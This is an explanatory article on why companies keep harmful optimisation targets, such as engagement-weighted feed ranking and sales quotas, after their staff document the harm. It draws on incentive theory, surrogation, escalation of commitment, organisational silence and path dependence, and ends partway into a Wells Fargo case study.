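# Why companies keep harmful AI objectives after they know of the harm

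## What it means for a company to be stuck with a harmful AI target

Companies that run social networks, video services, advertising systems and chatbots build software that learns to raise a number, such as the minutes people spend in an app, the clicks on an advertisement, or the share of chatbot answers that users approve of. This number is called an objective, or target. The term also covers a number that a company rewards a team of employees for raising. Some targets cause harm. In several documented cases, a company's own staff found the harm, wrote it up and proposed a remedy, but the company kept the target, sometimes for years.

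### How a target enters a product

A social media feed shows the mechanism most plainly. When someone opens the app, a ranking system estimates how likely that person is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each available post. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

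Engagement means the responses in this sum and anything else users do on a service that the company can count, such as visits or time spent. X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's documentation describes the same design, a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

The weights given to likes and comments can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A political taunt with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so the taunt ranks higher, even if nobody at the company likes taunts. With a comment weight of 2, the photograph would rank higher, by 0.22 to 0.13.

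Real ranking formulas often have hundreds of additional terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Some terms push posts down. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that a formula Twitter published earlier gave a high weight to the predicted chance that a user would click "not interested". A company can also add a new target as another term. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes how the company added a term for videos that a user's friends have reacted to, in the formula for Facebook's short videos. Meta designed the term to maximise overall video engagement.

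Engineers propose such changes constantly, and companies use A/B tests to help decide which ones to release to everyone. The company gives one random group of users the new version, leaves another on the old one, and compares the two on a list of metrics. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify uses those metrics to recommend whether to release a change. Success metrics are those the team wants to raise. Guardrail metrics may fall, but only within a margin the team sets beforehand. The test must show that δ > −m, where δ is the effect of the change and m is the margin. In the paper's example, a team tries to increase minutes of music and makes minutes of podcasts a guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. A change passes if at least one success metric improves, every guardrail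 holds, no metric has clearly deteriorated, and the experiment itself was sound.

This is sensible engineering, but a harm that no metric on the list captures cannot stop a launch. As Schultzberg and colleagues note, a company can also require every experiment to show that it does not hurt important company metrics. If engagement is one of those, a change that reduces harm but lowers engagement too much can fail the test without any executive having weighed the harm. Software now makes some of these decisions. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that read the test results of a recommendation system and return a verdict of keep, extend or discard. A severe fall in a guardrail metric blocks the change, and a moderate one sends it to a human reviewer.

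Above the single test sit the goals of teams and of the whole company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to "maximise" something:

| Level | What the target decides | Usual period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | The order of items for one user | Each time the feed loads | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
| Launch test | Whether one change goes out | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views, quality |
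| Team goal | Whether a team's work over the period succeeded | 6–12 months | Change in views, daily users, quality |
| Company goal | What the business as a whole aims for | Ongoing | Daily users, revenue, views of rule-breaking content |

Companies measure team goals with a holdout, a random group of users kept on an old version for months so that slow effects can appear. These slow effects can reverse quick ones. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer of the terms that push down clickbait and other poor material. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with views up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. A team that relied on a two-week test would have removed these terms and counted the change as an improvement.

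### How a measure takes the place of its purpose

A company tracks likes because it wants users to return, advertisers to pay and, if it takes its mission statement seriously, users to be glad they visited. A ranking system cannot measure these outcomes when it orders a feed, so the company uses a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for them. Engagement is a good proxy for keeping people on a service. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly chronological feeds in a 2020 experiment, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months.

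Engagement does worse as a guide to what people want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company asked viewers how well videos matched their interests and found that its earlier methods of inferring interest had a precision of only 48.3%, meaning that more than half of the interests they identified were not true interests. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured feeds around values they chose themselves, and the resulting order had no correlation with the order of their engagement feeds. This shows that the choice of proxy greatly changes the ranking, but it does not prove that the engagement feeds were wrong, because people may choose loftier values in a study than they live by. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, acknowledged the gap in 2018, when he wrote that people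 engage more with content close to the limit of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe the general problem. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control the outcome (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more an indicator matters for decisions, the more the people judged by it will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) adds another cause, that organisations tend to pick what is easy to measure. The historian Jerry Z. Muller gives the standard examples of police officers who record serious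 crimes as minor ones when promotion depends on the crime rate, and surgeons who turn away difficult patients when their success rates become public.

Both laws explain how a good measure goes bad, but not why an organisation would keep it after noticing. An older literature addresses that question through goal displacement, the process by which a means replaces the purpose it was meant to serve. The sociologist Robert Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 study of political parties, observed that socialist parties had come to treat organisation as their essence because it was the only means to socialism. They would sooner give up internal democracy than weaken the party machine. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, stress the role of material interest in his account, in which leaders live off the organisation and so come to protect its survival and their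 own positions. They also describe the March of Dimes, an American movement that raised money for polio research. When a vaccine arrived in the 1950s, the movement had a full-time staff and long-term contracts for its premises, and it took up birth defects instead of disbanding.

Robert K. Merton described a less self-serving process in his 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An organisation needs reliable staff, so it instils devotion to the rules. Staff then come to value the rules for their own sake ("an instrumental value becomes a terminal value") and apply them in situations the rule-makers never foresaw. His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of residence in the United States.

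Unlike Michels's leaders, Merton's officials mostly do not know what they are protecting. Merton thought it "much too facile" to blame resistance to change only on vested interests, because people also defend routines out of pride in their craft. Arguments about technology companies today involve the same disagreement.

### Lock-in

A company is in lock-in with a harmful target when four conditions hold together:

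1. The target is in use, at any level from the ranking formula to the company goal.
2. The company's own staff have evidence that it does harm.
3. People in the company know of a workable alternative.
4. The target stays.

A company that does not know about the harm fails the second condition. It may be careless, and it may have avoided looking, but ignorance calls for a different remedy. A company that finds the harm and soon corrects it fails the fourth condition, and has made an ordinary mistake. How soon it must act is a matter of judgement. A proper holdout takes six to twelve months, so a company that waits for one to finish before acting may just be careful, but this does not justify a delay of several years.

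An alternative is "workable" if the company could build it and withstand any loss from adopting it. The definition has to allow for some loss, because otherwise it would exclude every case in which the company had something to lose. The size of any loss has to be measured, and it differs between products. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several ways of reordering people's feeds to reduce polarisation, using a browser extension to record how long they used each platform. It found that, taken together, the new rankings lowered active time on Facebook and Reddit and raised it on X. An executive may therefore be wrong to assume that a gentler ranking would reduce use of a particular service.

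An internal experiment, a survey or a careful analysis of complaints is enough evidence of harm to meet the condition, even if it falls short of proof. How harshly to judge the people who set the evidence aside depends heavily on how strong it was.

### Three explanations for why a target stays

One explanation is organisational structure. The weights, launch tests, guardrails and team goals all refer to the same few metrics, so a proposal to change the target is judged by processes built around that target. Short tests favour quick gains, and the team that finds a harm is often not the team that owns the metric. Employees can also make the target harder to change without any bad intent, through surrogation (treating a measure as if it were the goal) and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing course because they chose it). If this explanation is right, the record should show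 that alternatives were dropped during reviews and handovers, with no clear moment at which anyone chose the harm.

Another view is that leaders know about the harm and choose profit. They receive the evidence, see how much revenue or growth an alternative target would cost, and reject the alternative. If this view is right, the record should contain an identifiable decision, ideally with an estimate of that cost, and the company should keep the target until keeping it costs more than dropping it.

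The explanation most favourable to companies is that leaders reasonably doubt the evidence, or judge that the target's benefits outweigh its harms. Critics usually take this explanation less seriously than they should. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations, too little for most experiments to detect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who received a major ranking change with a group kept off it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. An internal document from 2020 described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

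Yet finding no effect on average is only weak evidence that no one is harmed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and that diet videos harmless to most viewers could badly affect someone with an eating disorder. Experiments that compare individual users also miss effects on publishers, who adapt what they produce to the ranking. So a leader can sincerely doubt the harm, and can also find that doubt convenient. The company's next steps help show whether the doubt is sincere, because a company that is really unsure should commission better measurement and act on the results.

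The explanations can overlap. Executives choose the team goals, and a structure that nobody repairs after repeated warnings begins to look like a choice.

### Five questions, and the limits of the record

To compare companies as different as a bank with sales quotas and a chatbot maker, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. What did the company optimise?
2. What did it know, and when?
3. What alternative did it have?
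4. Who declined the alternative, and why?
5. What changed in the end?

Knowing who refused to change the target is the most useful evidence for telling a structural problem from a deliberate choice. Knowing what finally led the company to change it shows which force was effective, whether that was a law, a court order, a fine, publicity, pressure from customers or better measurement. If the company changed the target after a new study, that supports the explanation that it honestly doubted the harm. This explanation is less convincing when the company acted only under a court order, although a company may also settle or comply while still believing it was right.

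The answers rest on incomplete and selectively released evidence. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that much industry practice remains private, and they credit recent leaks for part of what outsiders can now document. Many of their citations are to a single archive of leaked Facebook papers, which makes Facebook look unusually well studied and perhaps unusually bad. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers select documents to support a charge. Companies reply that the extracts lack context, and sometimes they have a point. A memo expressing concern shows what its writer believed, but not that an executive read it or that colleagues agreed. But the company usually has the missing context and can choose whether to publish it.

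The known cases also overrepresent companies that failed to fix the problem, and this bias is harder to correct. When staff report a problem and a manager fixes it the following month, there is seldom a lawsuit or a leak, so outsiders can find little about it. Nobody can therefore use the known cases to estimate what share of harmful targets companies keep.

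## Why organisations keep targets they know are bad: theory and experiments

Researchers in economics, accounting, psychology and sociology have proposed several ways a harmful target could stay in use even if no one in the company wants the harm. Most of their evidence comes from factories, hospitals, a space agency, and experiments in which students and online volunteers acted as managers, so it applies to technology companies only by analogy.

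### Paying for what is easy to count

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects examples of organisations that reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage. One American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but rarely about overpayments. Asking a doctor to clarify a claim would have hurt another metric, the share of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

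The company's pay rises did little to correct this. Outstanding employees received 5%, almost everyone else 4%, and people guilty of gross negligence 3%. But an employee who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. The company hoped for good performance, but its pay rules mainly rewarded attendance, and employees responded by attending reliably.

Kerr suggested four causes. Managers are drawn to simple numerical standards, they overemphasise the visible parts of a job, and they sometimes put fairness ahead of efficiency. The fourth cause is hypocrisy, since the organisation may be getting the behaviour it wanted all along, whatever it says in public. This complicates any accusation of folly, which assumes that the company really wants the behaviour it says it hopes for.

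Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that rewarding one thing while hoping for another can be sensible, because modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A platform that pays its staff for growth while urging them to be careful might be hypocritical, or it might be trying to balance the two goals.

Kerr worked from anecdotes, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a mathematical model of an employer and a worker who has more than one task. In the simplest case, there is only one task. The worker puts in effort t, which the employer observes only through a noisy measure, x = t + ε. The wage is a fixed sum plus b for every unit of x. Effort costs the worker ct²/2, and each unit is worth 1 to the employer. The worker adds effort until one more unit costs as much as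 it pays, so t = b/c.

A higher b therefore buys more effort, but it also makes the worker's income depend more on luck. A worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for this, which comes to rb²σ²/2. The best b maximises what the two sides gain together, t − ct²/2 − rb²σ²/2, and the answer is

b = 1 / (1 + r c σ²)

where

- b is the incentive weight, the pay for each unit of measured performance;
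- r is the worker's aversion to risk;
- c is how steeply the cost of effort rises (with a high c, effort responds little to pay);
- σ² is the variance of the noise ε, so a large σ² means an unreliable measure.

A company can count engagement precisely. If r = c = 1 and the engagement measure has σ² = 0.25, its weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Harm is much harder to measure. If the company's best estimate of it has σ² = 9, the weight on harm is 1/10 = 0.1. The company then pays eight times as much for engagement, even though it values a unit of either kind of work equally. A bonus tied to a very noisy measure depends mostly on luck, and an employer has to pay staff extra to accept that risk.

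This calculation assumes that time spent on one task doesn't reduce the time available for the other, but a single team may do both. If an hour on engagement earns 0.8 and an hour on reducing harm earns 0.1, and the team can move hours freely between them, it will spend all the hours it works for the bonus on engagement. Raising the engagement bonus makes this worse, even if the reward for reducing harm stays the same.

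A sensible employer would anticipate the shift and pay less for engagement. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how much less for the extreme case in which one task cannot be measured at all. With the cost slope c set to 1 for both tasks, their formula becomes

b₁ = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(1 − k²))

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more engagement work and a little more harm reduction are worth to the company, σ₁² is the noise in the engagement measure, and k, between 0 and 1, is how much harder one task becomes as staff work more on the other. With r = 1 and σ₁² = 0.25 as before, and B₁ = B₂ = 1, the engagement weight is still 0.8 when the tasks do not compete (k = 0). At k = 0.5 it falls to 0.42. As k approaches 1 it falls to zero, and the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. The formula applies only if staff do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, which is consistent with Holmstrom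 and Milgrom's assumption that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit.

B₂ is the value to the company, which may differ from the value to everyone else. If the harm falls entirely on users and does not affect the company, B₂ is zero, and at k = 0.5 the best engagement weight rises back to 0.84. The same equation therefore describes both a conscientious company that cannot measure harm and a company that is indifferent to it. Once the harm is known, the conscientious company should weaken its engagement bonus, but the indifferent one still has no reason to. A fine or the loss of an advertiser would give it one by raising B₂.

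Holmstrom and Milgrom also proposed remedies other than lower bonuses. An employer can restrict what workers do, roughly as a guardrail metric does in an A/B test. It can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A platform that sets up a separate safety team is following this advice. But the two workers in the model do not need each other's consent, so splitting the jobs does not solve the problem of a safety team that must persuade a growth team to accept a lower growth figure.

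The model fits some facts about ordinary businesses. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research which found that where individual sales were hard to measure, makers of electronic components tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay.

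*Field Experiment in Multitasking* (Organizations and Markets, 2013) describes an experiment in Chinese factories by Fuhai Hong and colleagues, who observed that the theory was decades ahead of the evidence. They offered workers a bonus for quantity and also tracked quality. Workers on a flat wage produced much more, but quality dropped sharply, while workers already on piece rates produced slightly more at the same quality. Rewarding quantity can therefore divert effort from quality, but how much depends on how people were paid before.

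### Hospital targets and the quarrel over goals

The largest field evidence comes from public services. From 2001 the British government gave English hospitals star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of badly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Reported waits fell a great deal, but some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside emergency departments until staff were ready to start the clock on a four-hour limit. An eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

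Bevan and Hood argued that managing by targets assumes that the measured part of the work represents the whole and that people will not game the measure. They could not establish how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. Good figures suited both hospital managers and ministers, so neither had much reason to check them. *When Performance Goals Backfire*, in Government Executive, reports that Hood proposed vigorous audits and data collection by third parties.

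Something similar happened at American hospitals for military veterans, which had a 14-day target for appointments, too few staff to meet it, and bonuses for seeing patients promptly. Employees in Phoenix falsified the waiting times, investigators found the same practice elsewhere, and the cabinet secretary responsible resigned. Bonuses do more damage in some organisations than in others. *A Good Servant But a Poor Master* (Asselineau, Grolleau and Mzoughi, 2022) reports a study of public organisations by Speklé and Verbeeten, who found that using performance measures for incentives hurt performance, but less so where contractibility was high, meaning roughly that an organisation could specify and measure its goals well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict much the same.

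The English case also suggests that a harmful target need not always be dropped, because long waits harm patients too. A minister who knew about the ambulances could reasonably have kept the four-hour limit and sent in auditors, but keeping it without auditors is harder to excuse.

Management scholars have argued over how far such stories generalise. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues compared goals to a prescription drug that managers had been handing out over the counter. They did not dispute that specific, challenging goals raise performance, which hundreds of experiments had shown, but they warned of side effects. In one experiment they cite, students proofread a paragraph with grammar and content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students given an explicit goal to correct one kind. In another, participants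 with difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality. In a third, people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had narrowly missed the goal.

The article's business cases are more vivid but less well supported. Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and managers approved it without full safety checks. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, Ford's executives later found that the fuel tank could catch fire in a crash, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a repair, and did not change the design.

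The legal scholar Gary Schwartz disputed the story that Ford chose harm for profit with the Pinto in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the notorious calculation for federal regulators. It concerned fuel leaks when cars rolled over, covered American cars generally, and used the regulators' own figure for the value of a life. It did not estimate what Ford would pay in court. Readers could misinterpret a technology company's leaked memos in the same way.

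Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading researchers on goal setting, replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused their critics of relying on anecdotes and misreporting studies, and pointed out that their own work had already described the pitfalls and how to avoid them. They were right that a list of disasters cannot show how often goals cause them. The experiments on proofreading and misreporting do not have this weakness, but they show only that side effects occur, and laboratory results give little evidence of how large those effects are in a business.

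The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that goals strongly influence where people direct their effort, and it follows that a bad goal strongly misdirects it. The type of goal also matters. In an experiment by David Welsh and colleagues, reported by Government Executive, 61% of people with a goal for results inflated their performance, compared with 44% of people with a goal for learning.

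Neither side spends much time on leaders who have seen the damage and leave the goal in place. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* compares complaints about metrics to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. On this view, executives choose the metrics and should answer for them. Holding them responsible seems fair once they know about the harm, but less fair before then.

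### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Surrogation affects people who have stopped distinguishing the measure from its purpose, whereas incentives work on people who can still tell them apart. Suppose a company wants to delight its customers and tracks its progress with a survey. After a while its managers think the strategy is to raise survey scores, and they may pester customers for high marks without seeing that anything has gone wrong.

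Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether pay encourages surrogation. They drew on the psychological theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A manager asked "Are our customers happy?" might instead answer "What was the score?" In two experiments, they varied whether managers' pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal or several. Those paid on one measure were more prone to surrogation. Having several measures seems to remind people that each is imperfect.

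The same three researchers found another remedy in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013). Managers who took part in choosing the strategy surrogated less. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help. Holding long meetings to explain a company's mission to staff, after executives have settled the metrics, is therefore unlikely to reduce surrogation much.

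Using several measures may not help a social media platform if they all measure engagement. Likes, comments, shares and minutes all count how people respond to what they see, so a team that tracks all four may be just as confident that it is measuring what users value as a team that tracks only one. A survey of regret or satisfaction would be a better reminder that engagement can differ from what users value than a fifth engagement measure would.

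Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, studied the effect in an experiment with eighty online participants, each playing the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. They had to choose among nine cheaper ways of treating the water. All nine kept the water within acceptable limits but could lower its quality, with possible risks for the very old, the very young and the sick. Half the participants received a fixed $5 for the decision, and the other half received a share of the savings. Akinyele also told half of them that the city council was rigid about saving money and half that it was flexible and took warnings into account.

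Participants paid a share of the savings averaged 6.98 on a scale from 1 to 9, where a higher choice counted as more surrogation. Those with fixed pay averaged 4.56. The council's attitude made no significant difference (6.03 for the rigid council and 5.58 for the flexible one). Akinyele interprets the effect of pay as surrogation. A simpler explanation is that people whose pay rose with the savings chose more savings even though they fully understood that the water would get worse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a company's records often can't either.

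*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared brain activity when people read phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Measures produced more activity in regions that respond to concrete words, and people who showed more brain activity and took longer to respond surrogated less. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people surrogate partly because they rush. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that flexible measurement systems reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing faster and investments had opportunity costs.

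Managers outside the laboratory do not always lose sight of the purpose behind a target. *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics*, published in FM magazine in August 2026, describes two case studies in the medical devices industry, where managers tried to reconcile competing demands for cost, quality and service while keeping the purposes of those demands in view. Medical device firms sell to hospitals that can complain about a faulty device, whereas a team running a recommendation system gets constant data on clicks and much less information about what clicks don't measure.

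Surrogation explains why a company might fail to see a problem. It explains less once an employee has written a memo on the gap between engagement and what users want. That employee has not surrogated, though the memo's readers still might, for instance by replying that users must like the product because they use it so much.

### Defending one's own decision

A manager who understands the memo may still have a personal reason to resist. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the experiment that started research on escalation of commitment. Business students played an executive at an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for research. They then learned how that division had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. The others made only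 the second decision, after reading that a different executive had made the first.

Students who had made the original choice and learned that it had gone badly gave the same division about $13 million of the new money. Every other group gave the previously chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. The extra spending appeared only when students were both responsible for the choice and aware that it had gone badly. Staw concluded that people invest more to justify a decision they feel responsible for. Students who had inherited a failing decision gave less, so a struggling division's need for money does not explain the difference.

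Later research gives the idea mixed support. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that personal responsibility for the first decision and money already spent are both associated with more escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one failed repetition of Staw's experiment, from 2021, and one with mixed results, from 2022. Successful experiments are easier to publish, and a meta-analysis can pool only the studies that researchers report, so the true effect may well be smaller than the pooled one.

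The obvious remedy is to have someone else review the decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this remedy in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, because the advice had come mainly from studies of students. They found support, under some conditions, for making different people responsible for the first decision and for later ones.

This remedy conflicts with the one for surrogation, because choosing a strategy helps managers remember what the measure is for but also gives them a decision to defend. A company could get some of both benefits by letting the people who use a metric help choose the strategy behind it, then having outsiders decide a year later whether the metric still serves that strategy. An executive who sponsored a ranking change and also runs the review of its harms is badly placed to do either job well.

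### Bad news that does not travel

Evidence of harm may not reach anyone who can act on it. Kerr observed that companies hope employees will be candid and report bad news early, but often reward them for reporting good news, true or not, and for agreeing with the boss. He noticed the same problem in how companies evaluate consultants and new management programmes. The staff who ought to evaluate a programme are often the ones who persuaded top management to buy it, and they collect flattering anecdotes instead of evaluating it.

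In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence about problems is often a property of a whole organisation, not just of timid individuals. In their account, it begins with managers who fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralise decisions and give employees few formal ways to raise criticism. Employees conclude, from their own experience and each other's stories, that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The article presents no new data, but its theory explains why nobody may discuss a problem that many people know about.

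The best-known case study is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. They came to expect damage they had once considered abnormal, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the advice. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection.

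Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the rules, the division of labour and the volume of paperwork had hidden how serious the danger was. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Her account supports the structural explanation for lock-in. It does not clear everyone of blame, since the managers who pressed the engineers that evening had heard the warning directly. But it shows how a warning can be on file for years without its readers seeing the significance that investigators later see in it.

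Fear of reporting bad news can also distort A/B tests, because someone chooses which test to run, for how long and on which metrics. *Hyperopic Search* presents a mathematical model in which managers who fear that a poor result will cost them their jobs design experiments that are likely to succeed but teach the organisation little. The problem goes away if the organisation can see how managers design their experiments and can commit in advance to how it will judge them. Otherwise it must either replace some good managers or keep some bad ones. In the model, replacement is the better choice when there is little uncertainty, and promising to keep managers whatever their results is better when there is a lot. The harms of a new ranking system are highly uncertain, so on this reasoning a company that wants its teams to test honestly should avoid punishing them for bad results.

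### Everything built around one number

A new executive who receives honest news and has nothing to defend may still find the target hard to replace. Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch described why in *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009). At first an organisation has many options. Then a decision, sometimes a small one, starts a self-reinforcing process that narrows these options until one pattern dominates.

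They named four forces that drive the process, and it is easy to see how each could apply to an engagement metric:

- **Coordination.** When every team reports the same number, teams can compare results and settle disputes. A team that adopts a different number loses this advantage.
- **Complementarity.** Test software, dashboards, revenue forecasts and bonus rules all fit the metric, and each becomes less useful without it.
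- **Learning.** Engineers get better at predicting clicks because they have years of practice and data. A new target starts with neither.
- **Expectations.** People work towards the metric because they expect executives and investors to keep asking about it.

Investors' expectations can measurably affect what companies do. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a study of companies that frequently issued quarterly earnings reports. These companies were more likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts than those that reported less often, but they invested less in research and development.

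The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in the 1990s that supporters of path dependence had found few real examples of avoidable waste. They accepted that history shapes outcomes and that people regret some choices later. But they doubted that people often stay with an arrangement they know is worse when they could feasibly change it, because someone could usually profit from the improvement. This objection is good where a bad target harms the company itself, but weaker where it harms users, because the company may gain nothing by reducing that harm and nobody else can change its ranking formula.

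Companies can also use the theory as an excuse, since almost any large system is expensive to change and an executive can cite the expense whether or not it is the real reason. Sydow and colleagues held that an organisation can break a path by restoring at least one real alternative. A company that believed itself trapped could start by testing another target on a small share of users, and its claim to be trapped is unconvincing if it has never tried.

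### What to look for in a company's records

These mechanisms should leave different traces in emails, presentations and bonus plans. They also differ in what ought to move the target.

| Mechanism | Traces to expect | What should move the target |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Bonus plans with heavy weights on growth and little or nothing for reducing harm; staff who say safety work earned them no credit | A better measure of harm, or a cost to the company for causing it |
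| Surrogation | Documents that use "engagement" and "value to users" as synonyms; replies to critics that cite usage as proof of satisfaction | Measures of the purpose itself, or a role for staff in choosing the strategy |
| Escalation of commitment | Sponsors of the original decision who ask for more time and money after bad results, or redefine success | A new decision-maker with no stake in the original choice |
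| Silence | Researchers' warnings that grow milder with each summary and disappear before they reach executives | A direct route to the top, or publicity |
| Path dependence | Managers who accept that harm exists but point to forecasts, tools and dependent teams; approval for small fixes but not for a new target | Investment in an alternative until it works at full scale |

The right-hand column is more useful because people choose their words in documents carefully but cannot so easily stage events. If a target survives three changes of leadership, escalation by its original sponsor cannot be the main reason. If executives received the full warning and kept the target, subordinates' silence was not the cause. If a company obtained a reliable measure of harm and still left its bonuses unchanged, noise in the measure does not explain why.

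Some evidence fits more than one explanation. A company's bonus plan may ignore harm because the company could not measure it or because it did not care. The plan's date matters more than its wording. A plan that predates the first internal study of the harm shows little, but renewing it two years after the study is much stronger evidence that the company did not care. A request for further research is also ambiguous, because it could come from an executive with honest doubts or from one defending an old decision. An executive with honest doubts should be willing to say in advance which result would change the decision.

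Silence is the hardest mechanism to document because its main effect is that staff don't write their concerns down. Investigators have to reconstruct it from drafts, differences between versions of a presentation, and former employees' sworn testimony. If there are few records, the company may have known little, or its staff may have learned not to put their concerns in writing.

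## Wells Fargo's account-opening quotas

To meet sales quotas, staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. No AI system was involved, but the case is relevant because investigators had records of its whole course, from the first warnings in 2002 to the end of the quotas in 2016. The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which lawyers working for the bank's independent directors interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents.

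Those directors had an interest in the findings. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called such reports only nominally independent. The bank released this one two weeks before its shareholders' meeting, and ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended voting against all four directors in charge of it. The directors blamed managers much more than the board. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, signed in 2020, is a useful check because it contains a statement of facts that the bank admitted was true.

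### From one ratio to a daily quota

Wells Fargo told investors that its main strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It measured success by its cross-sell metric, the number of accounts and products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. This was a reasonable proxy, since a household that keeps its savings, cards and mortgage at one bank is probably fairly content there. But the metric also counted unused debit cards for up to four years. Some executives' pay depended partly on the metric's growth.

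Carrie Tolstedt ran the bank's regional branches from 2002 and its whole retail division, the Community Bank, from 2007. She and Matthew Raphaelson, her head of strategy and finance, were responsible for the sales goals, which rose nearly every year until 2013. People in the bank called them "50/50 plans" because leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. The goals passed from regions to branches to individual bankers, and daily reports ranked managers. In early 2012, a banker with about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one with 13 could earn $800. Sales counted for a third of a district manager's bonus requirements.

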